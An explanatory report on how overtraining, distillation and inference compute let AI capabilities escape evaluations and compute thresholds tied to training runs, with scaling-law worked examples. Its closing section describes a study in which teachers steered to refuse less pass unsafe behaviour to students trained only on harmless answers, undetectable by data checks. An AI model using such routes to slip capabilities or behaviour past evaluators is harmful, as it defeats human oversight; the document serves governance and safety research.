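# How the split of compute between training, distillation and inference changes what AI capability evaluations must catch

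## Training compute, inference compute and what a capability test assumes

AI developers test their most capable models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out a multi-step cyberattack, before releasing them. Many of these tests, and many of the laws and company policies that call for them, are tied to the training run, the large computation that produces the model. But computing power, or "compute", can produce capability in other ways too. Suppose a model passes its tests and goes on sale. A year later, another company has trained a smaller model on its answers, and the smaller model can do what the testers were looking for. Or a customer lets the original model work on a task for a hundred times as long as the testers allowed, and it succeeds where it had failed. Neither case requires a new training run large enough to trigger another test. Which checks tied to the training run would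 still catch the capability, and what other checks would be needed?

The sums involved can be small. In a controlled test by the research group Epoch AI, the model GLM 5.3 built working exploits for six versions of the Firefox browser at about $1,000 each (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). It did so by working backwards from security patches that had not yet reached users. GLM 5.3 is an open-weight model, which anyone can download, run and modify. A tester who stopped every attempt at $50 could have recorded six failures.

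### Counting the operations

Compute here means an amount of arithmetic, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is roughly one addition or multiplication. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law-journal article from the Institute for Law & AI, likens the total to the distance a car has travelled. In that comparison, a chip's FLOP per second would be the car's speed. Heim and Koessler (2024) calculate in *Training Compute Thresholds* that one Nvidia A100 chip running at full speed for a week performs about 1.9 × 10²⁰ FLOP.

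A language model is a large set of numbers, called parameters or weights, that turn a text into a prediction of what comes next. The model processes and produces text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. In pretraining, developers run trillions of tokens through the model and adjust the weights to improve its predictions. Post-training then prepares the model for use by training it on worked examples (fine-tuning) or rewarding good answers (reinforcement learning). Inference is running the finished model on a request, which normally leaves the weights unchanged.

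Two rules of thumb give the cost of all this, and both go back to *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020). To process one token, a model uses each parameter in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N parameters needs about 2N operations. Training adds a backward pass, which works out how each weight should change and costs about twice as much as the forward one, or 4N. That makes 6N for every training token. With D training tokens:

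- training compute ≈ 6 × N × D
- inference compute ≈ 2 × N for each token processed

The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) adopt the training formula and apply it to a language model with 3.8 billion parameters and 3.3 trillion training tokens, which gives 6 × 3.8 × 10⁹ × 3.3 × 10¹² ≈ 7.5 × 10²² FLOP. Running the same model takes 2 × 3.8 × 10⁹, or 7.6 × 10⁹, FLOP per token. An attempt at a task that uses 10,000 tokens therefore takes 7.6 × 10¹³ FLOP, and one a hundred times longer takes 7.6 × 10¹⁵, about a ten-millionth of the training compute. A user can afford a hundred times more inference compute for an important task, and using it does not change the model's training compute.

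Across all users, however, total inference compute exceeds training compute once the model has processed 3D tokens, here about ten trillion. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* notes that a widely used system can pass that point by several orders of magnitude.

These formulas describe dense models, which use every parameter on every token. Many current models send each token through only part of the network, and for those N should count only the parameters in use. The formulas also omit the compute used for attention, which relates each token to earlier text. The fuller formula in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* implies that, in the standard design, attention adds n/(12d) times the main term, where n is the number of tokens in view and d is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it). At a width of 8,000, the two terms are equal at about 96,000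 tokens. For a long run by an agent (a model that works through a task in many steps with software tools), 2N per token can therefore be well below the true figure.

### From a test to a release decision

A dangerous-capability evaluation tests whether a model can do something that could cause severe harm. It differs from an alignment test, which checks whether a model behaves as its developers intended, because even a perfectly obedient model can be dangerous if someone misuses it. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a 2026 guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, defines a capability as dangerous when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". By that definition, the same skill can matter a great deal for a novice but hardly at all for a state laboratory that already has it.

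Some evaluations give the model a task to finish alone. The UK government's AI Security Institute uses a simulated network attack called The Last Ones and scores the model by how many of 32 milestones it reaches. Other evaluations measure what people can do with the model's help. In one study that CSIS cites, non-experts with a leading model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, compared with people who had only the internet. Yet a trial with 153 participants in a real laboratory found no significant effect on finishing the multi-stage work. The two results are compatible because writing a protocol and carrying it out are different constraints, and each study tested only one of them.

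Every result also depends on elicitation, which is evaluators' effort to draw out a model's best performance with tools, prompts, fine-tuning and inference compute. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) point out in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* that a failed task may mean only that the model ran out of tokens. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions, evaluators have typically allowed about 64,000 tokens an attempt. McFadyen and colleagues allowed five million, and scores kept rising well past the usual limit. A failure therefore shows only that the model did not do the task with the elicitation it was given, whereas a success shows that it can.

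The next step varies by company, and OpenAI's procedure is a fair example. Under the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI does not deploy a model that reaches a "High" capability threshold until safeguards sufficiently reduce the risk of severe harm. At "Critical", the safeguards must also be in place during development. According to OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, an internal Safety Advisory Group reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards, judges the remaining risk, and recommends to the company's leaders whether to deploy. In June 2025, when its models came close to the High threshold in biology, OpenAI set out plans to strengthen safeguards, widen testing and add security controls. By November 2026, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described separate controls for research, internal use and public release. How strict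 those controls are still depends heavily on the capability finding, so if testers miss a capability, the company may never add the safeguards it would have required.

### The assumption, link by link

In *Comprehensive AI governance requires addressing non-model capability gains*, Goemans, Altman and colleagues (2026) call this approach model-level governance. They define it as measures informed by a model's capability profile, such as evaluations of the model, access controls on its weights, and training it to refuse harmful requests. Export controls on chips and protections for whistleblowers fall outside this definition. They write that the core assumption of model-level governance is that a model's capability profile depends mainly on the compute and data used to train it.

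Spelled out as a basis for release decisions, the assumption has four links:

1. The training run fixes what the model can do.
2. Training compute predicts which runs matter.
3. A test near the end of the run measures the capability.
4. The result stays valid after release.

Later sections test each link. None of them was foolish when people began to rely on it, and it helps to see why.

Training fixes a model's capability only in the narrow sense that the weights stop changing. A release decision relies on the stronger assumption that whatever users add afterwards makes little difference. In 2024 Heim and Koessler recommended counting only pretraining compute, partly because fine-tuning usually took about 1% as much. The highest figure they knew of, apart from a small robotics model, was 14%. But they also cited estimates that improvements made after pretraining can raise capability as much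 as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would. Goemans and colleagues note that, since late 2024, post-training itself uses a lot of compute.

The case for training compute as a predictor rests on scaling laws, which describe how a model's prediction error, or loss, falls smoothly as developers train with more compute. Heim and Koessler argue that compute correlates with loss, loss with capability and capability with risk, but concede that none of these correlations is perfect. Capability can jump abruptly as loss falls. In the work that led to GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 language model, early versions scored close to zero on a test of addition, subtraction and multiplication, and performance then jumped at around 2 × 10²² FLOP, according to *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*. The same article reports an estimate that better algorithms have the same effect as doubling training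 compute every nine months. If that rate held for three years, a developer could reach a given capability with a sixteenth of the compute, and models just under a fixed compute threshold would be much more capable than when it was set, even if no one tried to evade it.

Testing near the end of a training run made sense when a model answered in one short pass and evaluators could try roughly what users would try. With agents that work through millions of tokens, evaluators have to choose where to stop. A result can also go out of date even if the weights don't change, because inference gets cheaper, someone writes better tools, or another developer trains a model on the original model's outputs. In that last case, the finding may still be correct about the original model, but the capability now exists in another model, whose training run may have been too small to prompt a test.

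### Trigger and stand-in

Laws and company policies can use training compute to determine who must test their models. Under the EU's AI Act, for example, certain duties begin when training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. Laws and policies can also use training compute as a stand-in for capability, to judge how dangerous a model is, which is a harder question.

Heim and Koessler support using training compute as an "initial filter" to identify models that may need further scrutiny. They argue that evaluations should then determine which safeguards a model ultimately needs, because training compute is too crude for that. It works as a filter because developers can calculate it cheaply and estimate it before a run starts, and outsiders such as cloud providers can check it without seeing the model. Heim and Koessler compare it to the user threshold in the EU's Digital Services Act, which requires risk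 assessments from online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union but doesn't treat the user count alone as proof that a platform is harmful.

Using compute as a trigger for testing requires different assumptions from using it as a stand-in for danger. A trigger works if few dangerous models fall below the threshold, even if many harmless ones fall above it and some testing is unnecessary. A stand-in has to rank models by danger, and compute fails to do this across different kinds of model. MegaSyn, a drug-design system far smaller than any frontier language model, produced tens of thousands of candidate toxic molecules in under six hours once researchers had set it to seek toxicity instead of avoiding it. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, which describes the case, therefore treats a threshold as "a filter and a trigger for further scrutiny".

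In practice, a compute threshold meant to trigger testing tends to become a stand-in for danger. A regulator who excuses a model from testing because its training run was small has implicitly judged how dangerous it is. That judgement can be wrong if distillation or inference compute makes the model more capable than its training compute suggests, and a model below the threshold gets no test that could correct the mistake. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the main threshold regimes impose no duty based on inference, but still wants to keep thresholds as a pre-screen. That seems right, provided that nobody treats low training compute as proof that a model is safe.

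### How model-level governance fails

Goemans and colleagues describe three ways in which model-level governance can deteriorate. Elicitation failure means developers find it harder to draw out the capabilities that users will later reach. Mitigation failure means developers find it harder to hold back a dangerous capability they have already found, which can happen even when the test was perfect. Overhang cost is the expected harm from failing to elicit a capability. It can rise while the tests stay equally accurate, because missing a capability may do far more harm in a strong model than in a weak one.

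Their paper concentrates on elicitation failure and on "non-model gains", which are improvements from inference compute, added software or restricted assets without any advance in the base model. Small models trained for longer and models trained on another model's outputs don't fit that category well, because each has new weights and its own training run. For these models, the problem may start earlier, with the question of whether anyone is obliged to test them at all.

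Goemans and colleagues themselves raise the serious objection that the base model still limits what extra inference or software can achieve. Like most such demonstrations, Big Sleep, a Google DeepMind system that was the first agent built on a language model to find a previously unknown software vulnerability, relied on a model at or near the frontier. If that pattern holds, testing the strongest models catches most of what matters. Goemans and colleagues reply that a wider range of people can do harm as widely available models improve, even if the frontier still sets the upper limit. The objection looks correct about that limit, which is a good reason to keep testing frontier models. But an attacker needs only a model that is good enough for the attack, and a weaker model given enough inference compute may be good enough.

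## Small models trained on far more data than is compute-optimal

A small model can be strong if its developer trains it on far more text than models of its size normally get. Developers call this overtraining, and they do it deliberately because it reduces the compute needed for every later use. Overtraining takes more training compute to reach a given level of performance, so a check tied to training compute mostly handles it well. But more people can run a small model, and they can run it many more times with the same compute.

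### The Chinchilla formula

In 2020, *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* advised developers to use most of any extra compute to make models larger. With ten times the compute, they should use 5.5 times as many parameters and 1.8 times as many training tokens. In *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained over 400 models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, and found instead that size and data should grow in equal proportion. They then trained Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. This took about as much compute as the earlier model Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in 57 subjects, Chinchilla scored 67.6% and Gopher 60.0%.

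Hoffmann and colleagues summed up their training runs in one formula for the loss L, the model's average error in predicting the next token:

L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even a perfect predictor would have, because earlier words rarely determine the next one. A/N^α is the loss added by having too few parameters to represent every pattern in the text, and B/D^β is the loss added by training on a limited amount of text. The fitted constants were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, α = 0.34, B = 410.7 and β = 0.28, so doubling N cuts A/N^α by about 21%, and doubling D cuts B/D^β by about 18%. The formula assumes that the model sees each token only once, as *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training* (2026) points out, so its predictions may not hold when a developer runs out of new text and has to repeat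 some.

Suppose a developer has a fixed training budget C. Since C ≈ 6ND, choosing N also settles D, at C/(6N). A larger model shrinks the size penalty but leaves fewer tokens to train on, which swells the data penalty. Setting the derivative of the loss to zero gives the best compromise:

αA/N^α = βB/D^β

If α and β are equal, D/N is the same at every budget. In practice they are close, and *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) gives this as the reason the best ratio hardly changes with compute. Hoffmann and colleagues estimated that compute-optimal training uses about 20 billion tokens for a model with 1 billion parameters and 1.5 trillion for one with 67 billion, which led to the rule of thumb of 20 tokens per parameter.

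This calculation counts only training compute, so twenty tokens per parameter is optimal only if we ignore the compute needed to run the finished model.

### A small model that nearly matches a large one

The table shows the formula's results, using the original constants, for Gopher, Chinchilla and a model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens, which matches the size and token count of Meta's Llama 3 8B.

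| | Gopher | Chinchilla | Overtrained 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 280 billion | 70 billion | 8 billion |
| Training tokens | 0.3 trillion | 1.4 trillion | 15 trillion |
| Tokens per parameter | 1 | 20 | 1,875 |
| Training compute (FLOP) | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.9 × 10²³ | 7.2 × 10²³ |
| Size penalty | 0.052 | 0.083 | 0.175 |
| Data penalty | 0.251 | 0.163 | 0.084 |
| Predicted loss | 1.99 | 1.94 | 1.95 |
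| FLOP per token when run | 5.6 × 10¹¹ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ | 1.6 × 10¹⁰ |

The 8-billion-parameter model takes 22% more compute to train than Chinchilla and has almost the same predicted loss, but it uses just over a ninth of the compute per token when run. After about 1.1 trillion tokens of use, the inference compute saved equals the extra training compute.

This comparison makes the small model look somewhat better than it is. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) reconstructed the data from one of the original paper's charts and refitted the formula. They found that the original fit implies an optimum of about 70 tokens per parameter, which contradicts both the paper's other methods and the ratio used to train Chinchilla itself. The fitting procedure had stopped too early, and rounding made the published constants less accurate. The revised constants (E = 1.8172, A =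 482.01, α = 0.3478, B = 2085.43, β = 0.3658) give an optimum of about 20.

With these constants, the predicted losses are 1.97 for Chinchilla and 2.02 for the 8-billion model. More data could not close that gap, because E and the size penalty alone add up to 1.99 for the small model. The revised fit also implies that overtraining takes more extra compute. A compute-optimal model could reach the 8-billion model's loss with less than a fifth of its training compute, compared with about half under the original constants. Both fits describe models built and trained like Chinchilla, and Llama 3 differs in its data and design.

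### Adding the cost of use

Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, put the cost of running the model into the calculation. They fix the loss a developer wants and look for the model size and training data that minimise

6 × N × (training tokens) + 2 × N × (tokens processed in use)

If a model will be used at all, the size that minimises total compute is smaller than the Chinchilla rule gives. The Chinchilla optimum minimises the training compute needed to reach a given quality, so training a slightly smaller model on slightly more data adds almost nothing to training compute, while inference compute falls in direct proportion to the number of parameters. The best size depends on how much use the developer expects. A developer who wants the quality of a compute-optimal 13-billion-parameter model, and expects it to process 2 trillion tokens, can use 17% less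 total compute by training a 7-billion-parameter model on more data. For the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model and 10 trillion tokens of use, the best choice is a 13.6-billion-parameter model trained on 2.84 times the data, which uses 28% less total compute.

The case for smaller models is even stronger when measured in money rather than operations. A model writes its output one token at a time, and chips doing this may reach only about 1% of their peak speed, compared with around 50% in training. Sardana and colleagues estimate that a compute-optimal 70-billion-parameter model that processes 2 trillion tokens during inference needs 1.3% more operations than the most efficient alternative of equal quality, but costs 36% more than the cheapest one.

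The original formula was based on runs with at most about 100 tokens per parameter, so Sardana and colleagues also checked whether extra data still helps far beyond that. They trained 47 models with between 150 million and 6 billion parameters. The smallest kept improving up to 10,000 tokens per parameter. The larger ones also showed no plateau, though the team had the resources to train them only up to 1,000. But the gains came more slowly than the formula predicts when fitted to ordinary runs, which is another reason to think the 8-billion-parameter model's true loss would be higher than 1.95.

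### Many attempts from a small model

Sardana and colleagues counted the tokens a model processes, but not what a user gains by trying the same task repeatedly. For some tasks, such as finding a working exploit, a user can make many attempts and keep whichever one succeeds. Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, work out what a developer should train for that kind of use. They choose the model size N, the training tokens D and the number of attempts k together, within two budgets:

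- training: 6ND ≤ C_train
- inference: 2Nk ≤ C_inf

The inference budget covers one token in each of the k attempts. A model half the size therefore gets twice as many attempts on the same budget, and how it compares with the larger model depends on whether the extra attempts make up for its weaker answers.

They modelled the outcome in two ways. One adds a fourth term, G/k^γ, to the Chinchilla formula as a penalty for making too few attempts, where k is the number of attempts. The other predicts pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and allows for some questions being harder than others. They fitted both to results from 106 models of 5 million to 901 million parameters on eight tasks. Four were existing benchmarks, one on predicting the last word of a passage and three made up largely of science questions. The other four were synthetic question sets on simple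 knowledge, arithmetic, cause and effect, and spatial reasoning. Under both approaches, the optimal model is much smaller, and trained on much more data, than under the Chinchilla rule.

To validate this, Roberts and colleagues refitted both approaches to only the 85 existing models and used them to predict the performance of 21 overtrained models they had trained. Both predictions were too optimistic, the loss-based one by 2.8% and the accuracy-based one by 8.4%. They also compared the models directly, with 2.56 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for training and 2 × 10⁹ FLOP per token for inference. The best overtrained model beat the best Chinchilla-style model on all eight tasks. On the arithmetic questions, a model with 37 million parameters solved 57.9%, while the best Chinchilla-style model, with 901 million, solved 18.4%. The inference budget allowed about 27 attempts by the smaller model and one by the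 larger.

Some of the other wins mean little because the scores were close to zero, such as 0.14% and 0.07% on ARC-Easy, a science benchmark. Fine-tuning on the science questions made the comparison more informative, and the overtrained models kept their advantage. On SciQ, an overtrained model with 149 million parameters scored 56.1%, while a model with 901 million parameters scored 29.0%. The best amount of overtraining was somewhat lower after fine-tuning, but still well above what the Chinchilla rule recommends.

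Every model in the study had under a billion parameters. Roberts and colleagues extend their forecasts to 10²⁵ FLOP, about 400,000 times the training compute of their largest runs. With so large an extrapolation, the direction of the result is more credible than its size.

The figure of 2N per token also understates the compute each attempt takes, because it leaves out rereading earlier text, which a model does for every new token it writes. *Kinetics* (Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues, 2025) included this work and found that earlier studies had overrated small models. The stored record of earlier text shrinks much more slowly than the model does. Qwen3-32B has about 53 times as many parameters as Qwen3-0.6B, but its record of 32,000 tokens takes up only 2.3 times as much memory (8 gigabytes against 3.5). On competition mathematics, the paper found that users of Qwen3 models below about 14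 billion parameters did better by switching to a larger model than by running more attempts or allowing longer reasoning. In another model family, the threshold was 7 billion. So the almost ninefold saving in the worked example holds for short answers but shrinks on long ones. Techniques that reread only part of the record recover some of the lost saving.

### How far developers have gone

GPT-3 and Gopher were trained on one or two tokens per parameter, according to the survey *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), and Llama 3 8B was trained on roughly 1,900. *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* (Ruiloba Portilla, 2026) measured the trend across many models. For each model with known size, data and training compute, it divided the actual size by the size the Chinchilla rule recommends for that compute, then fitted a line to these ratios against publication date.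 The ratio is multiplied by about 0.58 each year, so it halves roughly every 15 months.

Models can still grow in absolute terms while following this trend. If training compute quadrupled in a year, the recommended size would double, and a model on the trend line would be 16% larger than its predecessor. The figure also combines changes in model design with changes in how much extra data developers choose to use. For models that send each token through only part of the network, Ruiloba Portilla counts only the parameters in use, so a shift towards that design lowers the ratio even if developers' preference for extra data stays the same. The method can include only models whose size and amount of training data are known or estimated, and many developers of closed models do not disclose these figures.

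### Which checks overtraining defeats

Overtraining does not help a developer keep a model under a training-compute threshold. In the worked example, a threshold of 6.5 × 10²³ FLOP would cover the 8-billion-parameter model but not Chinchilla, even though Chinchilla's predicted loss is slightly lower. A developer who wanted the lowest loss below the threshold would train on about 20 tokens per parameter.

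The results of Roberts and colleagues complicate this a little, because the best model a developer can train below the threshold is an overtrained one if users will make many attempts. The threshold still counts every operation in the training run, but a regulator who set it by looking at single answers from compute-optimal models will have underestimated what an overtrained model can do over many attempts. A test that allows one attempt per task will also underestimate this. Post-training can widen the gap between single-attempt and many-attempt scores. In *Compute Aligned Training*, Ousherovitch and Tewari (2026) tuned a model for 64 attempts, which raised its pass@64 from 59.8% to 67.6% but lowered its single-attempt score from 15.8% to 13.5%.

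Checks based on parameter count work much worse. A rule exempting models below 10 billion parameters would exempt the 8-billion-parameter model but require a test of Gopher, which is 35 times larger and has a higher predicted loss. Ruiloba Portilla argues that size matters alongside training compute, because larger models seem to gain more from extra inference on harder tasks. That is a good reason to record a model's size, but it doesn't justify exempting small models.

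Small models can also be used without supervision by more people. At the usual two bytes per parameter, the weights of an 8-billion-parameter model take up 16 gigabytes and fit on a single A100 chip. A 70-billion-parameter model's weights take up 140 gigabytes and need at least two of the largest A100s. If the weights are open, someone with one chip can have the small model attempt a task repeatedly for weeks without any provider seeing the requests.

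### What small models lose

Overtrained models can be harder to adapt. In *Overtrained Language Models Are Harder to Fine-Tune*, Springer, Goyal and colleagues (2025) took versions of OLMo-1B, an open model with a billion parameters, saved at different points in its training, and fine-tuned each to follow instructions. Before fine-tuning, versions with more training always did better. Afterwards, the version trained on 3 trillion tokens did up to 3% worse than the one trained on 2.3 trillion, and no better than one trained on 1.5 trillion. The researchers traced this to models becoming more sensitive to changes in their weights as training continued. When they added random noise of a fixed size to the weights of small test models, those trained for longer lost more performance, and eventually the loss outweighed the gain from the extra training.

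This could hinder an attacker who wants to fine-tune an open-weight model for a harmful task, but probably not by much. The measured losses are a few per cent, and Springer and colleagues did not see the effect in models with 7 billion parameters trained on up to 3 trillion tokens. That is only about 430 tokens per parameter, so the effect might still appear in models of that size at Llama 3's higher ratio.

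Developers can also reduce this fragility. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) links it to the usual practice of changing the weights less and less towards the end of training. In *Sharpness-Aware Pretraining Mitigates Catastrophic Forgetting*, Watts, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a billion-parameter OLMo model on 50 billion tokens in a late phase of training, using a method that favours weights that still work when slightly altered. The model lost 31% less of its earlier ability than one trained with the standard recipe when they fine-tuned it on mathematics, and 40% less when they compressed its weights to four bits each.

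More fundamentally, a small model may never learn some skills, however long it trains. In *Why Larger Models Learn More*, Huang, Wurgaft and colleagues (2026) inserted artificial tasks into the training data of models with between 4 million and 4 billion parameters, and varied how often each task appeared. Only the larger models learned the rare tasks. The small models had enough capacity to represent them, but training on more common data kept overwriting what they had learned from one example before they saw the next.

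This is compatible with the steady improvement that Sardana and colleagues saw at 10,000 tokens per parameter, because loss is an average over all text and a rare skill contributes almost nothing to it. A small model's loss can keep falling for trillions of tokens while the skill never appears. Huang and colleagues did not test heavily overtrained models, so nobody has shown where this limit lies for a model like the 8-billion-parameter one.

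The result is reassuring only about dangerous skills that a model might pick up by accident. An 8-billion-parameter model trained on general text may well lack some specialised skill that a 70-billion-parameter model has, and an evaluator would be right to report it missing. But Huang and colleagues also found that a small model can learn a task if it appears often enough in the data. Someone who wants a small model to have the skill can therefore train it on examples written by a larger model that already does.

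## Distillation inside one company

A company with a large model usually wants a cheaper one to sell beside it, and often makes it by distillation. The company trains a small model, the student, on the outputs of the larger one, the teacher. Helen Toner, who leads a technology-policy centre at Georgetown University, called this routine at the major AI companies (Toner (2026), in *Testimony before the U.S. Senate Committee on the Judiciary*). Her example was the Gemini Flash series, which Google distils from larger Gemini models.

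Overtraining adds to the training compute counted toward a threshold. Distillation can reduce that count, because the student benefits from compute used in the teacher's training run. The company may also rely on safety tests of a larger model when it releases the student.

### Three ways to teach a student

The classic method makes the student match the teacher's probabilities. Hinton, Vinyals and Dean (2015), in *Distilling the Knowledge in a Neural Network*, developed it for image and speech recognition. A classifier gives each possible answer i a score z_i, then converts the scores into probabilities:

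p_i = exp(z_i/T) / Σ_j exp(z_j/T)

T is called the temperature and is normally 1. Ordinary training gives a model only the right answer. Hinton and colleagues wanted the student to learn from the teacher's probabilities for the wrong answers as well. A picture of a BMW has a tiny chance of being mistaken for a garbage truck and a far smaller chance of being mistaken for a carrot, and the difference reveals something about how the teacher generalises.

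At a temperature of 1, such numbers are too small to affect training. Suppose the teacher gives a handwritten 2 a one-in-a-million chance of being a 3 and a one-in-a-billion chance of being a 7. At a temperature of 20, the relative weights of 2, 3 and 7 become roughly 1, 0.50 and 0.35, and the student can learn from the differences. Its loss has two parts:

loss = w × T² × (−Σ_i p_i log q_i) + (1 − w) × (−log q_c)

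Here p_i and q_i are the teacher's and the student's probabilities at temperature T, and q_c is the student's probability for the correct answer at temperature 1. The weight w balances the two parts, and T² makes up for the weaker training signal from softened probabilities. On a standard set of handwritten digits, a large network made 67 errors. A smaller one made 146 after ordinary training and 74 when it also learned from the large network's probabilities.

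A language model's possible answers are the tokens in its vocabulary, so the teacher supplies a probability for every token at each position in a text, whereas ordinary training supplies one correct token. To use this method, a developer needs the teacher's weights or a service that reveals the probabilities. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) could not use it in *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* because OpenAI does not reveal these probabilities for o1-mini, their chosen teacher. A company distilling its own model already has the weights.

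Developers can instead have the teacher write text, such as worked solutions or code, and train the student on it like any other text. The student gets less information from each token this way, because it trains only on the tokens the teacher output. But this method requires only the teacher's answers, which any customer can buy. According to Toner, developers now commonly use distillation this way to produce training data.

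The teacher can also grade the student's own attempts. It may give one score for a whole answer, or a probability for each token the student wrote, which shows where the answer went wrong. The developer then trains the student to produce more of what scored well. This corrects the mistakes the student actually makes, whereas a student trained only on the teacher's solutions may not recover after making a mistake. Scoring whole answers takes only ordinary access to the teacher, but grading each token requires the teacher's probabilities for text that another model wrote.

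### How good the student gets

Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Scaling Laws*, measured how the first of these methods, matching probabilities, works at different scales. They trained teachers and students with between 143 million and 12.6 billion parameters, on up to 512 billion tokens. Their formula predicts the student's loss L_S from the teacher's loss L_T, the student's parameters N_S and the number of tokens D_S it learns from:

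L_S = L_T + g × (A/N_S^α + B/D_S^β)^γ

The part in brackets has the same form as the size and data penalties in the Chinchilla formula. The factor g reflects how hard the teacher is to imitate:

g = L_T^(−c₀) × [1 + (L_T/(d₁ × L̃_S))^(1/f₁)]^(−c₁f₁)

L̃_S is the loss the student would have reached through ordinary training on the same number of tokens. The remaining letters are positive constants that Busbridge and colleagues fitted to their results. The formula predicts losses to within about 1%.

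A better teacher has a lower L_T, which reduces the first term of L_S but increases g. The student improves overall up to a point, after which a better teacher produces a worse student. Researchers call this the capacity gap. Where it begins depends on the ratio of L_T to L̃_S, and so on how well each model learns, not just on their size. The teacher's size and training data affect the student only through L_T, so two teachers with the same loss produce equally good students, even if one took far more compute to train.

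When a good teacher already exists, distillation beats ordinary training until the student's compute or data reaches a certain level, where ordinary training catches up. That level is higher for larger students. If the developer must also train the teacher and wants only one student, ordinary training gives the better model at every budget.

These results concern average loss on English web text. They don't cover training on teacher-written solutions or graded attempts, and they don't predict how well a student will do at a particular skill such as coding. They also don't guarantee that a student is weaker than its teacher, since in some of the experiments the student ended with the lower loss. The formula cannot reproduce those cases because its second term is always positive.

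### Where the compute went

Busbridge and colleagues also add up the total cost. With the usual approximations for training and running a model, their sum becomes

total compute ≈ 6 × N_S × D_S + 2 × N_T × D_S + 6 × N_T × D_T

where N_T is the teacher's size and D_T is the number of tokens in its own training. For an illustration, take a teacher with 400 billion parameters that trained on 15 trillion tokens, and a student with 8 billion parameters that learns from 2 trillion.

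| | Compute (FLOP) | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Training the student | 9.6 × 10²² | 0.25% |
| Running the teacher to get its probabilities | 1.6 × 10²⁴ | 4.2% |
| Training the teacher | 3.6 × 10²⁵ | 95.5% |

The student's own training compute is about a hundredth of the EU AI Act's 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, while the teacher's is well past it. The gap is much wider if the company fine-tunes an existing 8-billion-parameter model on a billion tokens of the teacher's output, because the extra training takes only 4.8 × 10¹⁹ FLOP.

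Busbridge and colleagues leave out the teacher's training when the teacher already exists or the company also means to serve it to customers. That makes sense for a company deciding whether to distil, since the teacher's training costs the same either way. It makes no sense for an evaluator who wants to know where the student's capability came from. Dividing the teacher's compute among ten students has no obviously right answer, but a threshold that only triggers testing doesn't need one. A regulator could count the whole teacher ten times over, and the worst result would be some unnecessary tests. (A later section covers how laws count it.)

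When a developer trains a teacher and its only student from scratch, much of the compute goes to something other than training the student, even with the most efficient split. Busbridge and colleagues find that for students of up to about 3 billion parameters and budgets of up to about 10²¹ FLOP, most of the compute should go into training the teacher. With 10²⁵ FLOP or more, training the student and running the teacher should get roughly equal shares, and training the teacher should get much less.

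The Gemini Flash models show how many earlier models a new one can build on. Google DeepMind built Gemini 3.8 Flash on Gemini 3.7 Flash, according to *Gemini 3.8 Flash* (2026), its model card (the document a developer publishes about a model and its tests). Earlier cards trace the line back through 3.6, 3.5 and 3 Flash to Gemini 3 Pro. The cards give no training compute for any of the Flash models and don't identify which steps involved distillation. An outsider who learned the compute for the latest step would still know very little about what went into the model.

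### What a student picks up and what it loses

A student model can learn more from a teacher's outputs than its developer intended. Hinton and colleagues removed every 3 from the images they used for distillation, but the student still recognised 87% of the 3s in the test, and 98.6% after they corrected its learned bias against giving that answer. It had learned what a 3 looks like from the probabilities the teacher gave for images of other digits. A digit reader is very different from a language model, but the result suggests that removing a dangerous subject from a company's distillation data may not prevent the student from learning it.

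Unwanted behaviour can pass to a student in a similar way. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (Konig, Kazmi and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of it passes, using two chat models, Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-2-7B. The researchers found the direction in each model's internal activity that separates harmful requests from harmless ones. Pushing the activity the opposite way makes a model refuse less. They did this at five strengths and had each altered teacher answer the same harmless prompts, at most 1,000 of them. They then trained one student on each set of answers, and a control student on the unaltered teacher's answers.

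All the models then faced 100 harmful requests, with GPT-4.1 judging whether each answer was unsafe. The transfer ratio τ is the share of the teacher's deterioration that shows up in the student:

τ = (student's unsafe rate − control student's) / (weakened teacher's unsafe rate − unaltered teacher's)

At the strongest setting, the Qwen teacher's unsafe rate rose from 4% to 92%. Its student reached 60%, against 6% for the control, so τ = 54/88, or 0.61. The Llama student's rate was only 5% when its teacher's had reached 45%, but it jumped to 25% and then 33% at stronger settings, giving τ values of 0.25 and 0.32. The last value is less reliable because 19% of that teacher's outputs had become garbled.

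The students in this experiment started as copies of their teachers. Konig and colleagues cite earlier work suggesting that the effect may disappear when the two models have different origins, so a company that trains its small model from scratch may be less exposed than one that builds both models from the same base. The researchers did not try pushing the teacher in a random direction, which would have shown how much of the effect comes from disturbing the model at all. Still, someone checking the training data for harmful content would have found only harmless prompts and the replies to them.

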